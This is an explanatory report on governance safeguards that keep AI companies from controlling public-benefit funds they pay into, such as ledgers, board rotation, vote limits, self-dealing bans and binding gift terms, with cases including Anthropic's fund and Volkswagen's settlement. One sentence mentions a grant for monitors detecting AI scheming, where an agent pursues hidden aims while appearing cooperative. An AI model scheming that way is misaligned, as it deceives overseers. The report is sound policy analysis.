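# Keeping AI companies from controlling the public funds they pay for: ledgers, board rotation, limited votes and self-dealing bans

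## What these funds are and how a contributing company can control one

AI companies have begun to create funds, or wholly or partly finance them, with the stated purpose of benefiting the public. Such a fund holds money or shares and uses them to pay for things like research, charities, or support for people who have lost work. A contributing company is an AI developer that pays into one of these funds. The worry is that the company will also continue to run the fund.

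Not every gift raises that worry. In October 2026 Elon Musk pledged to give every American child a share of the rocket company SpaceX. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, put the gift at $10.5 billion and noted that Musk offered no details of how it would work. If the shares go straight to the children, there will be no board or grants budget, so SpaceX will have very little to control afterwards.

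Where a standing body holds the money, a company's control over it is a matter of degree. A company that owns a fund outright can make every decision itself, but even a company with one board seat in eleven may get most of what it wants if the other directors depend on it for next year's money or for the facts they use to make decisions. Assessing a company's control therefore means examining these dependencies as well as counting votes.

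### Three sorts of fund

The simplest kind is a fund for a company's own giving, such as the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic owns the fund outright and by 19 November 2026 had transferred 5% of its shares to it, worth about $70 billion at Anthropic's listing price, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026).

Several companies can also pool their money. The AI Safety Fund pays for research on the safety and security of advanced AI. It began in October 2023 and has raised more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a few philanthropic donors, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The forum, which is the AI developers' own industry association, now manages the fund.

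A government can also run the fund and take company money or shares into it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which awarded £27 million to 60 research projects in its first round. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the project's backers, with $7.5 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a much larger version, which would give the US government 5% of the company through a public wealth fund.

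The three kinds of fund differ mainly in who can say no to the company. In a company's own fund, nobody can unless the company has given an outsider that power. In a pooled fund, the contributors are rivals, and one may welcome a hard test of another's model. This rivalry is no check when their interests coincide, such as on whether to pay for research that would support stricter rules for the whole industry. A government can say no to all of them, but it has its own reasons to want their money and, if it holds their shares, to want them to succeed.

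### An illustrative fund

To make the safeguards easier to compare, this report applies them to the same hypothetical fund. Three AI companies have contributed to the fund, which holds $50 billion in their shares and gives away $2 billion a year. Its board has 11 members. The companies appointed three of them, and the other eight are independent directors, meaning that no contributing company appointed or pays them and they have no investment in any of those companies.

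These numbers are large but plausible, since the holding is smaller than Anthropic's transfer to its own fund. The yearly spending, about $2 billion or 4% of the holding, is roughly two hundred times what the AI Safety Fund has raised in total, and would probably make the fund the main source of money for some fields of research. If the shares pay no dividends, the fund has to sell about $2 billion of them each year to pay its grants.

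The *board* is the group of directors with legal authority over the organisation. It approves the budget, hires the chief executive and can often amend the rules. A *trustee* holds or manages property for the benefit of others, and many charities call their board members trustees. The $50 billion is an *endowment*, a stock of assets that an organisation keeps to pay for its work over many years.

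Directors and trustees owe a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to act with care and to put the interests of the fund or its beneficiaries ahead of their own. A director appointed by a company ordinarily owes this duty to the fund, not to the company. A *conflict of interest* arises when someone with this duty has another stake that could sway their decision. For example, one of the three company-appointed directors might hold stock options in their employer and have to vote on a grant to test that employer's newest model. The conflict exists even if the director votes honestly, so conflict rules usually apply whenever there is such a stake, without requiring proof of bad faith.

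### Why control matters

Some of these funds pay for research into harm that the contributing companies' own products might do. In December 2025 the AI Safety Fund announced a grant to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI agent pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. It also announced a grant to SecureBio for tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists nine other grantees. An alarming result from such research could delay a product or give regulators a reason to act. A company with influence over the fund could protect itself by favouring projects whose results are unlikely to hurt its interests, without having to suppress any findings.

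Support for workers raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of what the company's fund might address, and says the company had already committed $200 million to studying and dealing with the problem. Whoever pays displaced workers must first decide which workers AI displaced. A high count strengthens the case for taxing or restricting AI companies, so a contributing company has an interest in how those workers are counted as well as in the size of the payments.

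Holding shares also ties the fund to the companies' success. If the invented fund's holdings fall by a tenth, it loses $5 billion, or two and a half years of grants. Its eight independent directors own no stock themselves, but their duty to the fund gives them a reason to hope that the three companies prosper. The problem is worse for a government, because it also writes the rules. Abdullahi (2026) noted in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that OpenAI's idea raised this question of regulatory conflict.

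### Five channels of control

A contributing company can most visibly control a fund by appointing the people who run it. The AI Safety Fund shows how a fund can lose its independence in this respect without anyone obviously seeking to end it. An earlier edition of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the fund as "administered independently" by an outside organisation, Meridian Prime. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the forum took over the fund's management. According to the forum's *Our mission* page, an operating board of representatives from member companies oversees the forum. So the companies that paid into the fund now indirectly oversee the people who distribute its money. The fund's separation from its donors had depended on one contractor, and the published accounts mention no search for a replacement.

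Anthropic's fund starts closer to its donor. Its first managers are three of the company's co-founders and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of Anthropic's board. Shah is a partial exception to company control, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. But he is only one of four managers, so he cannot carry a majority vote alone. The managers take over only after Anthropic's board approves governance rules for the fund. 日本時事新聞 reports that the board decides the payouts until then.

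Control over future payments can give a donor more influence than a board seat, and it leaves less evidence. A donor that gives in instalments keeps this control until the last payment, because it can decide each time whether to give more. Anthropic's board may add up to 2% of the company's shares to its fund whenever the share price passes a milestone, the first of which is 50% above the listing price. At that price, on the company's mid-2026 share count, one such addition would be worth about $42 billion, and the board is free to decline to make it. People running a fund in that position will know what they stand to lose by annoying the donor, even if nobody threatens them.

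Altman has at other times proposed a different approach, a yearly tax on large companies of 2.5% of their market value, paid in shares. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, discusses this alongside OpenAI's formal proposal for a Public Wealth Fund, which policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to finance. A company would help set the terms of its own contribution under the formal proposal, whereas under a tax it could lobby over the rate but would have no instalment to withhold.

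A company that sets up a fund by itself is also the first to define the fund's purpose, before any director takes a seat. VandeHei and Allen raise this issue about Anthropic's plan when they ask who gets to define the public good. The Frontier Model Forum described the AI Safety Fund's mission as "aligned with the mandate" of the forum, which is to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security. That aim is respectable, and work on it may well be scarce, but it leaves out much that the public might want to know about AI companies, including their effects on wages and competition. Because directors owe their fiduciary duty to the fund and its purpose, an honest and wholly independent board will enforce a narrow purpose as faithfully as a captured one. If the invented fund's founding document confined it to technical research on AI models, its eight independent directors would be right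 to turn away an economist who wanted to count lost jobs.

A company can gain control when the fund keeps facts from the public or when the company keeps facts from the fund. In its December 2025 announcement, the forum named all 11 grantees and their projects, which is more than some donors publish. It gave the total, a little over $5 million, but no individual grant amounts, and it described the selection from over 100 proposals as rigorous without naming a reviewer. Outsiders can work out that the average grant was somewhat above $450,000, but not whether the projects most awkward for the companies received much less. Anthropic disclosed less at a comparable stage. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that three days after announcing its fund, the company had yet to disclose who would oversee it or receive its money. Anthropic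 named the first managers the following month and promised more detail on governance.

Withholding facts from the fund itself may matter more. The invented fund's directors have to decide when to sell shares in three companies whose managers know far more than the directors about what those shares are worth. The directors also have to judge research on the companies' models, and the researchers may need access to unreleased systems or failure records that only the companies can supply.

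The last channel is doing business with the fund. The closest documented parallel comes from Anthropic's own finances. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article that draws on the company's prospectus, Zinner (2026) describes how Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help it pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November 2026. That stock carries no general vote, but suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay. Zinner adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

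A public fund could end up in the same position. It might rent computing power from a contributing company, or store its data there, and find it costly to leave. Money can also return to a contributing company through the grantees. Suppose the invented fund gives a university laboratory $20 million, and the laboratory spends $5 million of it on access to a contributing company's models. A quarter of the grant has gone back to a donor as revenue, and the laboratory now depends on that donor's prices and goodwill. Anthropic already offers discounts on its Claude models to nonprofits and scientific institutions, so its customers and the fund's likely grantees overlap.

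### What the four safeguards reach

Four safeguards against these problems come up most often. A public ledger is a published, regularly updated record of the fund's receipts, holdings, payments and decisions. Rotation passes board seats to new holders after a fixed time. A limit on votes keeps contributing companies in a minority on the board. A ban on self-dealing forbids transactions between the fund and any person or company with power over it.

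| Channel | Public ledger | Rotation | Limited votes | Self-dealing ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the board | Shows who appointed whom | Ends long personal tenures | Stops the companies from winning a vote alone | No effect |
| Controlling future payments | Shows what arrived and when | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Defining the purpose | Shows which work gets money | No effect | Can prevent a later rewrite by the companies | No effect |
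| Controlling information | Opens the fund's own records | Brings in people with fresh questions | No effect | No effect |
| Doing business with the fund | Exposes contracts and prices | Weakens personal ties | Denies the companies the votes to approve a deal alone | Forbids direct deals |

None of the four measures prevents a company from using future payments to control a fund. A ledger can record that an expected transfer failed to arrive, and the publicity may embarrass the company, but a company with no obligation to pay has broken no rule. The measures also don't prevent companies from setting the fund's purpose when they draft its founding document. A limit on votes may stop them from narrowing that purpose later, but it comes too late to affect the original draft.

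These safeguards also have two narrower gaps. Rotating directors does not change who has the power to appoint them, so a company that appoints a new director every three years keeps a voice on the board, just as it would by appointing one for life. And a fund can only publish information it has, so its ledger would omit any test result that a company never shared.

Suppose the invented fund adopts all four safeguards, and one of its three companies then learns that a grantee has found a serious fault in the company's model. The company cannot outvote the eight independent directors, and its own appointee will leave when the term ends. The grant is on the public ledger, and the company has no contract with the fund to use as leverage. But it can still withhold the shares it had planned to add next year and refuse the grantee further access to the model. To prevent both, the fund needs terms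 that bind the company itself, and it has the most power to insist on them before it accepts the money.

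## Legal form and the terms on which the money arrives

Two documents determine much of what a contributing company can later do to a fund. The founding document sets the fund's legal form and usually specifies who can appoint directors, change the purpose or close the fund. The gift agreement, if there is one, sets how much the company must pay and when. Having eight independent directors out of 11 offers little protection if the company can dissolve the fund without their consent or has no obligation to pay next year.

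### Five legal forms

A *limited liability company* (LLC) is an ordinary business entity that its owners run under a private agreement. In US tax law, a *private foundation* is a charity that gets most of its money from one or a few donors, while a *public charity* draws on many donors or on government. A donor creates an *irrevocable trust* by handing property to trustees for a stated purpose and giving up the right to take it back. A legislature can also set up a fund by statute. The table shows how each form usually works in the US, though lawyers can vary much of this.

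| Form | Who appoints the people in charge | Who can dissolve it | Who can redirect the money | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned LLC | The owner | The owner | The owner | Almost nothing itself, though a listed parent reports what matters to investors |
| Private foundation | Whoever the bylaws name, often the donor | Its board, but the assets must stay in charity | Its board, within charitable purposes | A yearly return with grants, holdings, insiders' pay and large donors |
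| Public charity | Whoever the bylaws name | Its board, with the same limit | Its board, with the same limit | A yearly return, but donors' names can stay private |
| Irrevocable trust | Whoever the trust deed names | A court, or someone the deed empowers | The trustees within the deed, a court beyond it | Little or nothing if the trust is private, more if it is charitable |
| Statutory fund | Officials named in the statute | The legislature | The legislature | Usually audited accounts, and records on request |

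A company that wholly owns an LLC writes the LLC's governing agreement and ordinarily gets back whatever remains after debts if it closes the LLC. A charity's directors owe their duty to the charity, but Delaware courts have held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary should run it in the interests of its parent. An LLC's managers probably have much the same duty to the parent unless the agreement gives them other duties.

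An AI company could own its fund as a Delaware LLC and still give up the power to redirect the money. Delaware allows almost any terms in an LLC agreement, including one that bars amending the agreement or dissolving the LLC without a named outsider's consent. The weakness of this form is that the owner decides whether to include such a term.

A company that donates to a private foundation cannot get the money back. If the foundation dissolves, its remaining assets have to go to another charity or to a government for public use. The foundation must also pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year, and US law taxes most dealings between a foundation and its insiders. But the company can still choose the entire board and fill it with its own executives, so foundation status gives much weaker protection against the company directing the board.

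Public charities face looser rules, partly because they depend on more people. The invented fund would struggle to qualify as one. Under the usual test, at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from the public or from government, and gifts from any single private donor count towards that third only up to 2% of total support. If the fund's three companies gave all its money, only 6% would count. A more lenient test, for charities that can show other signs of public backing, still requires 10%. The fund would therefore be a private foundation unless it found many more donors or attached itself to an existing charity.

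The protection an irrevocable trust offers depends almost entirely on its deed. A donor who cannot take the property back may still keep the power to replace the trustees, or require them to return the money if the original purpose fails. The deed can also stay secret. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, holds one special share of Anthropic under an agreement that outsiders have not seen. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) pointed out that the trust has no duty to make public filings, and could only presume that the agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

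A statute can prevent the companies from appointing the fund's board, but lawmakers can later change the statute. Alaska's oil revenue fund has stronger protection than most because the state constitution protects its principal, though not its earnings. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the yearly payment to residents, which cut the payment to $1,022 each, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. A contributing company that wanted to redirect a statutory fund would have to persuade politicians to act, which is harder than calling a meeting of its own board and usually leaves more of a public record.

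### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic chose the form with the fewest fixed rules, an LLC. It said it preferred an LLC to a charity because of the "adjustability between different forms of giving", which might include large donations to ordinary nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people.

That reason has some merit. US charities may pay individuals, but they generally have to show that the recipients are in need or belong to another group that charity law recognises. A programme that paid everyone who lost a job to AI, including programmers with large savings, might not qualify. Foundation law also limits how much of one business a foundation and its insiders may together own, and a 5% stake in a founder-controlled company could well exceed that limit after a few years. Anthropic did not cite the ownership limit as a reason, but its lawyers almost certainly knew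 about it.

EconoTimes, citing the Associated Press, reported that LLCs face fewer disclosure requirements than charitable foundations. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs Ohio State University's accounting department, warned in the AP's report that if the fund spends money on things other than traditional charity, outsiders may struggle to judge how much good it does.

The critics and the company are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic could keep the wide choice of recipients it says it wants and still publish everything a foundation has to publish, including who receives the money. It could also give an outsider a veto over closing the fund. Wanting that choice doesn't explain why the fund has no minimum payout either. The people in charge of it can pay out nothing for as long as they think best, whereas a foundation holding $70 billion would have to pay out about $3.5 billion a year.

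For now, those people are Anthropic's directors. The planned handover to the four managers will matter if the fund's governance rules stop the board from overriding or removing them. Without such a rule, Anthropic could change the agreement under which the managers serve, because it will still own the LLC.

Experts who spoke to the Associated Press made a similar complaint about the company as a whole. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' financial interests. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), which carries the agency's report, reports that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. For the fund, that test might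 be a grant to a critic of the company, or a payout in a year when the share price has fallen.

Anthropic has promised that none of its shares in the fund will pay for lobbying or political giving, in the US or abroad. A charity would have had less choice, since US law bars charities from backing candidates and heavily taxes lobbying by private foundations. Anthropic's promise goes further than LLC law requires, but it is fairly narrow. It leaves the company free to lobby with its ordinary revenue, and it doesn't settle what happens if a nonprofit spends part of a general grant from the fund on lobbying.

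#### What stockholders approved and what has moved

When Anthropic announced the fund in October 2026, it made the 5% commitment subject to stockholder approval. By 19 November, when it filed the final prospectus for its stock market listing, it had transferred 846,840,960 shares. The transfer suggests that stockholders had approved the commitment, but the detailed account of the prospectus in 日本時事新聞 does not mention a vote.

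Published figures for the size of the stake differ. Anthropic gives 5%, while *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) lists the fund as holding 6.5% of all stock. The difference probably comes from which shares are counted. Anthropic's figure is a percentage of its *fully diluted* share count on 30 June, about 16.9 billion, which includes the shares that would exist if all stock options and convertible notes had already been turned into shares. The same holding is 6.5% of roughly 13 billion shares, which may be the number actually in issue after the listing.

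Economically, the shares have barely left Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes the fund as a new entity within the company. The public gains when the fund gives shares away or sells them and spends the proceeds, and the prospectus permits both. The fund's shares carry no vote, but they generally convert into ordinary voting shares when they pass to an unrelated holder. Anthropic expects to pay no dividends in the foreseeable future, so the fund will have no income from its shares until it starts selling them.

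The fund is also part of the roughly 20% of its shares that Anthropic has said will go to the public good. That total includes the co-founders' pledges to donate 80% of their holdings and a scheme under which the company matches employees' donations of shares. 日本時事新聞 reports that the prospectus describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, with each founder deciding the timing, size and recipients of their gifts. The matching scheme has already cost $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about 6% of operating expenses. The 20% therefore combines shares in a subsidiary, an existing company programme and personal intentions, and treating it as a single commitment would overrate it.

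### What the top-ups could add

The October announcement allowed the board to add up to 2%, called a top-up, for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline, but it didn't disclose the baseline or make clear how to count later increases. The final prospectus set the baseline at the $83 offer price, which Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the share sale closed, and set each new milestone 50% above the previous one.

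At $332 a share, four times the baseline, the compounding rule allows three top-ups, for a maximum of 11%. Fixed steps of half the original baseline would have allowed six, for a maximum of 17%.

| Top-up | Share price if each step is 50% above the last | Share price if each step is half the baseline | Fund's maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $124.50 | $124.50 | 7% |
| Second | $186.75 | $166.00 | 9% |
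| Third | $280.13 | $207.50 | 11% |
| Fourth | $420.19 | $249.00 | 13% |
| Fifth | $630.28 | $290.50 | 15% |
| Sixth | $945.42 | $332.00 | 17% |

Under the actual rule, the fund cannot reach 17% until the share price is more than 11 times the baseline. At the mid-2026 share count, the six percentage points between the two rules would be worth about $337 billion at $332 a share. These totals also assume that the share count stays the same and that the fund gives nothing away in the meantime.

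For a top-up, the closing price must be above the milestone on at least 90 of the latest 120 trading days, and the average over the ten trading days before the transfer must be above it too, so a brief spike is not enough. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to Zinner, so they would have to rise another 40% and largely hold that gain for more than four months before the first top-up became possible.

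Even then, the donor's board can decline to make a top-up. At four times the baseline, the original 5% would be worth about $281 billion and the three top-ups together about $337 billion, so more than half of what the fund could hold by then would depend on three separate board decisions.

The announcement compared the arrangement with executive pay at technology companies, where managers often receive more shares as the company's value rises. An executive whose contract promises shares at a given price can sue if the company withholds them, but nobody outside Anthropic appears to have such a right over the top-ups.

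### The Windfall Clause and the price of independence

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues working with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any future profits so large that they could not be earned without transformative advances in AI. The threshold is measured against world economic output, and the share a company owes rises with its profits, much as income tax rates rise with income.

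Suppose a clause required a company to pay 20% of any profit above 1% of world output. With world output at about $120 trillion a year, the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. A company that made a profit of $1.5 trillion would owe 20% of the extra $300 billion, or $60 billion, and a company that made $1 trillion would owe nothing.

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign early, while a windfall looks unlikely and a promise to share it costs little in expectation. A company that does not know whether it will win also has some interest in a rule that shares out the winner's gains. Once it has the profits, it has far more to lose by signing. A binding formula also removes the yearly negotiation, since the fund can enforce its claim and does not need to please anyone to get paid.

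Anthropic's fund receives assets sooner than it would under the Windfall Clause. The company made a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vonk. Of that, $94.3 billion was an accounting charge for the rise in value of its convertible notes and similar instruments, but the company also lost money on its operations. A promise based on profits would have produced nothing, whereas the gift of shares was worth about $70 billion on the day the company listed. A share gift with Windfall Clause terms for the top-ups, requiring the board to make them at each milestone, would combine early funding with a binding commitment.

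Letting a fund choose its causes independently can make companies less willing to commit money to it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), by Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack, extends a mathematical model of a race in which developers can improve their chances of winning by taking less care over safety. If the winner has to give part of its gains to causes that the losers also value, losing is less bad, and every developer has less reason to neglect safety. In the model, companies benefit from agreeing to such a clause under a wide range of conditions, and agree more often when the race is more dangerous. But their willingness to sign also depends on how much they dislike the causes that would receive the money.

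A much cruder calculation than theirs shows why. In it, two equally matched companies each have a 50% chance of earning $100 billion, and both pledge 10% of it. Let *v* be the value a company places on each dollar spent on the chosen causes, measured in dollars of its own money. Then *v* is 1 if the company would gladly have spent the money that way itself, 0 if it doesn't care about the causes, and negative if they harm it.

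The company gives up $10 billion if it wins and nothing if its rival wins, but it gets 10*v* billion dollars in value either way. Its average gain is 10*v* − 5 billion dollars. A company with a *v* of 0.8 gains $3 billion, one with a *v* of 0.2 loses $3 billion, and one with a *v* of −0.2 loses $7 billion. The last two may still sign if the pledge makes the race safer by enough to outweigh their loss, but they will need more persuading and have a reason to ask for a say in choosing the causes.

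This is a problem for anyone who wants independent funds but relies on voluntary contributions. An independent board is valuable largely because it might spend money on things the contributing companies dislike, such as a hard test of their newest model or research that supports a new tax. The more likely that is, the lower *v* becomes and the less the companies will want to give. A fund that raises money easily may do so because it poses no threat to the companies.

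The company and the fund can reduce this problem by negotiating the broad purposes once, in public, and then shutting the company out of decisions about individual grants. An early pledge also helps, because nobody yet knows which findings will be embarrassing. A legal obligation to pay avoids the problem altogether, but it requires passing a law or winning a court case. A company that dislikes a particular cause may honestly think the money would do more good elsewhere, and sometimes it will be right.

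### Money that arrives in instalments

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so the company cannot take back the money if it dislikes a ruling. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed $130 million, which it expected to cover about six years. It announced another $150 million in July 2022.

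The trust protected the money already in it, but it was never large enough to cover its spending from investment returns, and Meta was the only likely source of more money. The first commitment averaged about $22 million a year. If the trust spent 4% of its assets annually, like the invented fund, it would have needed around $540 million to pay that amount indefinitely. Meta, which made a profit of about $18 billion in 2019, could have afforded that.

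It is hard to say whether the need for renewals has affected any of the board's rulings. The board has often overruled Meta, which is evidence against timidity, but nobody can observe what it would have decided with permanent funding, or which criticisms its members might have put more strongly. Renewals give Meta leverage even if they have never changed a ruling, and Meta could have removed most of that leverage with a single larger payment.

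The AI Safety Fund has less protection. The grants it announced in December 2025 came to about half of everything it has raised since 2023, so it has to go back to the same few companies and philanthropic donors for more. Because the companies' association now manages the fund, they could let it lapse without visibly refusing money, just by not starting another fundraising round. Research groups hoping for later grants will know this too.

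In the invented fund, the size of this leverage depends on how the money comes in. If the fund already holds $50 billion, a company cannot reduce the $2 billion in yearly grants by refusing to give more. If the three companies instead each paid a third of the grants budget every year, one refusal would cut it by about $667 million the next year. The same 11 board members, eight of them independent, could behave quite differently under the two arrangements.

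Some delay is reasonable when a company cannot hand over everything at once. The gift agreement can then set a schedule, or a formula such as a fixed number of shares at each price milestone, and give the fund the right to sue for missed payments. A signed promise alone may not be enough, because US courts differ on when a promise of a future gift binds the giver. It is safer for the company to deposit the shares with a bank at the start, with instructions to release them on fixed dates regardless of what the fund publishes. The agreement should describe both the deposit and each payment as *irrevocable*.

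### Volkswagen's two obligations

Volkswagen's diesel emissions settlement allows a close comparison, because the company had to pay for two programmes with similar aims but controlled only one. Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Under agreements with US authorities in 2016 and 2017, it had to put about $2.9 billion into trusts that would pay for cuts in air pollution, and spend another $2 billion over ten years on charging stations and other support for electric vehicles.

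The court appointed an outside bank, Wilmington Trust, as trustee of Volkswagen's pollution money. The settlement divided the money among states, tribes and territories, mostly by the number of offending cars registered in each, and listed the kinds of project that qualified, such as replacing old diesel buses and trucks. Each state published a plan and chose its own projects. Volkswagen paid on the settlement's timetable and had no part in choosing the projects.

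Volkswagen spent the $2 billion through Electrify America, a subsidiary it created for the purpose. Regulators had to approve the spending plans, and the chargers had to be open to other makers' cars. But the subsidiary owned the network and kept the revenue. Rival charging companies objected early on that the penalty would fund a powerful competitor. In 2022 the engineering group Siemens bought a minority stake in a deal that valued Electrify America at $2.45 billion. The penalty left Volkswagen with most of a business worth more than the $2 billion it had to spend, though some of that value came from new investment and drivers did get thousands of chargers.

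The two programmes bought different things, so the comparison can't show which spent its money better. A charging network may well need a single operator in a way that bus replacement does not. But the comparison does show that ownership changes what a company gets out of a compulsory payment, even under regulatory oversight. An AI company's wholly owned fund could also benefit the company without breaking any rule, for example by paying for training courses that help workers but are built around the company's own models.

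Volkswagen also had to submit a new spending plan every 30 months. In 2017 California's air regulator asked for changes to the first plan, partly to bring more chargers to disadvantaged communities, and approved it only after the company revised it. Paying in instalments gave the regulator leverage, because Volkswagen already owed the money and could not settle the debt without the regulator's consent. Anthropic's top-ups give Anthropic the stronger position, because it owes nothing until its board decides to give.

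## Public ledgers

Strict terms in a gift agreement help only if somebody can tell when a company has broken them. A public ledger lets journalists, researchers and regulators check. Most grant-making bodies already publish some records, usually a list of grants and yearly accounts, but these rarely show what a donor asked for in return or where a grantee spent the money.

### What to record

For the invented fund, a useful ledger would need five kinds of record.

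| Record | Fields | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts | Giver, date, cash or number of shares, value, conditions, date of the next expected payment | Whether a company paid on time and what it asked for |
| Holdings | Shares in each company, voting rights, sales with dates and prices | How far the fund's wealth depends on each contributing company |
| Grants | Recipient, amount, purpose, dates, and the recipient's payments to subcontractors and suppliers | Who ends up with the money |
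| Decisions | Each director's vote, each recusal and the reason for it | Whether company appointees voted on their employer's business |
| Rejected applications | Number and value by subject, with the stage and reason for rejection | Whether some subjects fail unusually often |

Norway's sovereign wealth fund already publishes its holdings and its shareholder votes, so such disclosure is practical even for an investor in thousands of companies. The conditions on gifts are more sensitive. If a company gives $500 million on the understanding that none of it will pay for research on wages, a ledger entry with only the company's name and the amount makes the gift look like general support. The ledger should therefore include the gift agreement and any side letters.

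Rejected applications matter because the list of grants may not reveal that a company is steering the fund. Suppose the invented fund receives 200 proposals, 40 of which would test the contributing companies' models. It funds four of those 40 and 48 of the other 160. The list of grants would show four tests of the companies' models, which might seem reasonable. A summary of rejections would show that the fund approved 10% of the proposals for such tests and 30% of the rest. The gap doesn't prove bias, since the tests may have been badly designed, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask why so few were funded. A summary is enough to reveal the gap without publishing applicants' failures and unfinished ideas.

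### Dates, formats and identifiers

Yearly publication is too slow to affect many decisions. A US private foundation that makes a grant in January 2027 can wait until November 2028, with the usual extension, to file the tax return that lists it. By then the foundation may have renewed the grant. British government departments publish their payments above £25,000 every month, and the invented fund could do the same for receipts, grants and votes. It should report share sales only after they happen, because announcing a large sale in advance would invite traders to sell first.

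The records also need to be *machine-readable*, meaning that software can read each field directly, as it can in a spreadsheet with fixed columns but not in a scanned table. The columns must also mean the same thing to everyone who fills them in. The US Open Payments database, which lists what drug and device companies pay doctors, now has standard categories. Companies had reported the older data without a common template, so Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, had to sort through 155 categories and could match only meals and travel consistently.

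Names are a poor way to link records, because one company may appear under several spellings and own subsidiaries with unrelated names. A common identifier solves the spelling problem. Companies can use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that works across countries. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of such codes. It used clinicians' identification numbers to link drug company payments to prescriptions for about 1.25 million people. For subsidiaries, the ledger also needs the parent company's identifier.

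An independent auditor then has to check the ledger in both directions. Tracing ledger entries back to invoices and bank statements catches false entries, and tracing bank payments to the ledger catches payments that nobody entered. An ordinary financial audit does some of this, but it mainly tests whether the fund's accounts are fair overall and usually covers only the fund's own payments. Checking a random sample of grants down to the grantees' invoices would cost more. If the fund makes 200 grants a year and five have false supplier records, an auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 41% chance of finding at least one of them.

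### Following a $100 million grant

In March the invented fund awards $100 million to a university laboratory to study how AI agents behave during long tasks. Company A is one of the fund's three contributors. In June the laboratory agrees to pay $40 million for access to Company A's models, and the invoice comes from a subsidiary with a different name.

The grant entry shows $100 million going to a university. In September the laboratory reports its own spending, and the ledger adds a $40 million payment to a supplier, listing identifiers for the supplier and its parent company. Anyone can then search the fund's receipts for the parent's identifier and find that the same company gave shares to the fund. If the ledger omitted the university's onward payment, the supplier's parent or the donor's identity, readers couldn't use it to connect the $40 million to the donor.

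The payment may be sensible, since a laboratory that wants to study Company A's models can't buy them from a competitor. The company's profit is also less than the $40 million it receives. To help readers judge the payment, the ledger should list the price the laboratory paid, the company's usual price and the laboratory's reason for choosing that supplier. Whether the payment breaks a ban on self-dealing is a separate legal question.

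Common reporting formats would miss it, or rely on the laboratory to volunteer it.

| Format | What it covers | Would the $40 million appear? |
|---|---|---|
| US private foundation tax return | Recipient, purpose and amount of each grant | No, the record stops at the laboratory |
| 360Giving, a UK data standard for grants | Funder, recipient, amount, date and description | No, the required fields also stop there |
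| US federal subaward reports | Parts of a federal grant that the recipient passes on for others to carry out | No, buying a service from a supplier doesn't count |
| International Aid Transparency Initiative data | Payments that each participating organisation publishes | Only if the laboratory takes part and names the supplier |

The fund would have to fill this gap through its grant agreements. They could require grantees to report every payment to a contributing company, and payments above, say, $100,000 to anyone else. Grantees should also report whose model they bought as well as who sold it. If the laboratory buys access to Company A's model through a cloud provider, the invoice names the cloud provider, which passes some of the money to Company A under a private contract.

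### Making later edits visible

A fund could publish an honest entry and quietly change it once it became embarrassing. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The standard function SHA-256 produces a 64-character code, and changing a single digit of the text gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code.

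The fund makes a fingerprint of its first entry. It then adds that fingerprint to the text of the second entry, makes a fingerprint of the combined text, and repeats this for each new entry. The fingerprint of entry *n* is *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*), where H is the hash function, so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry.

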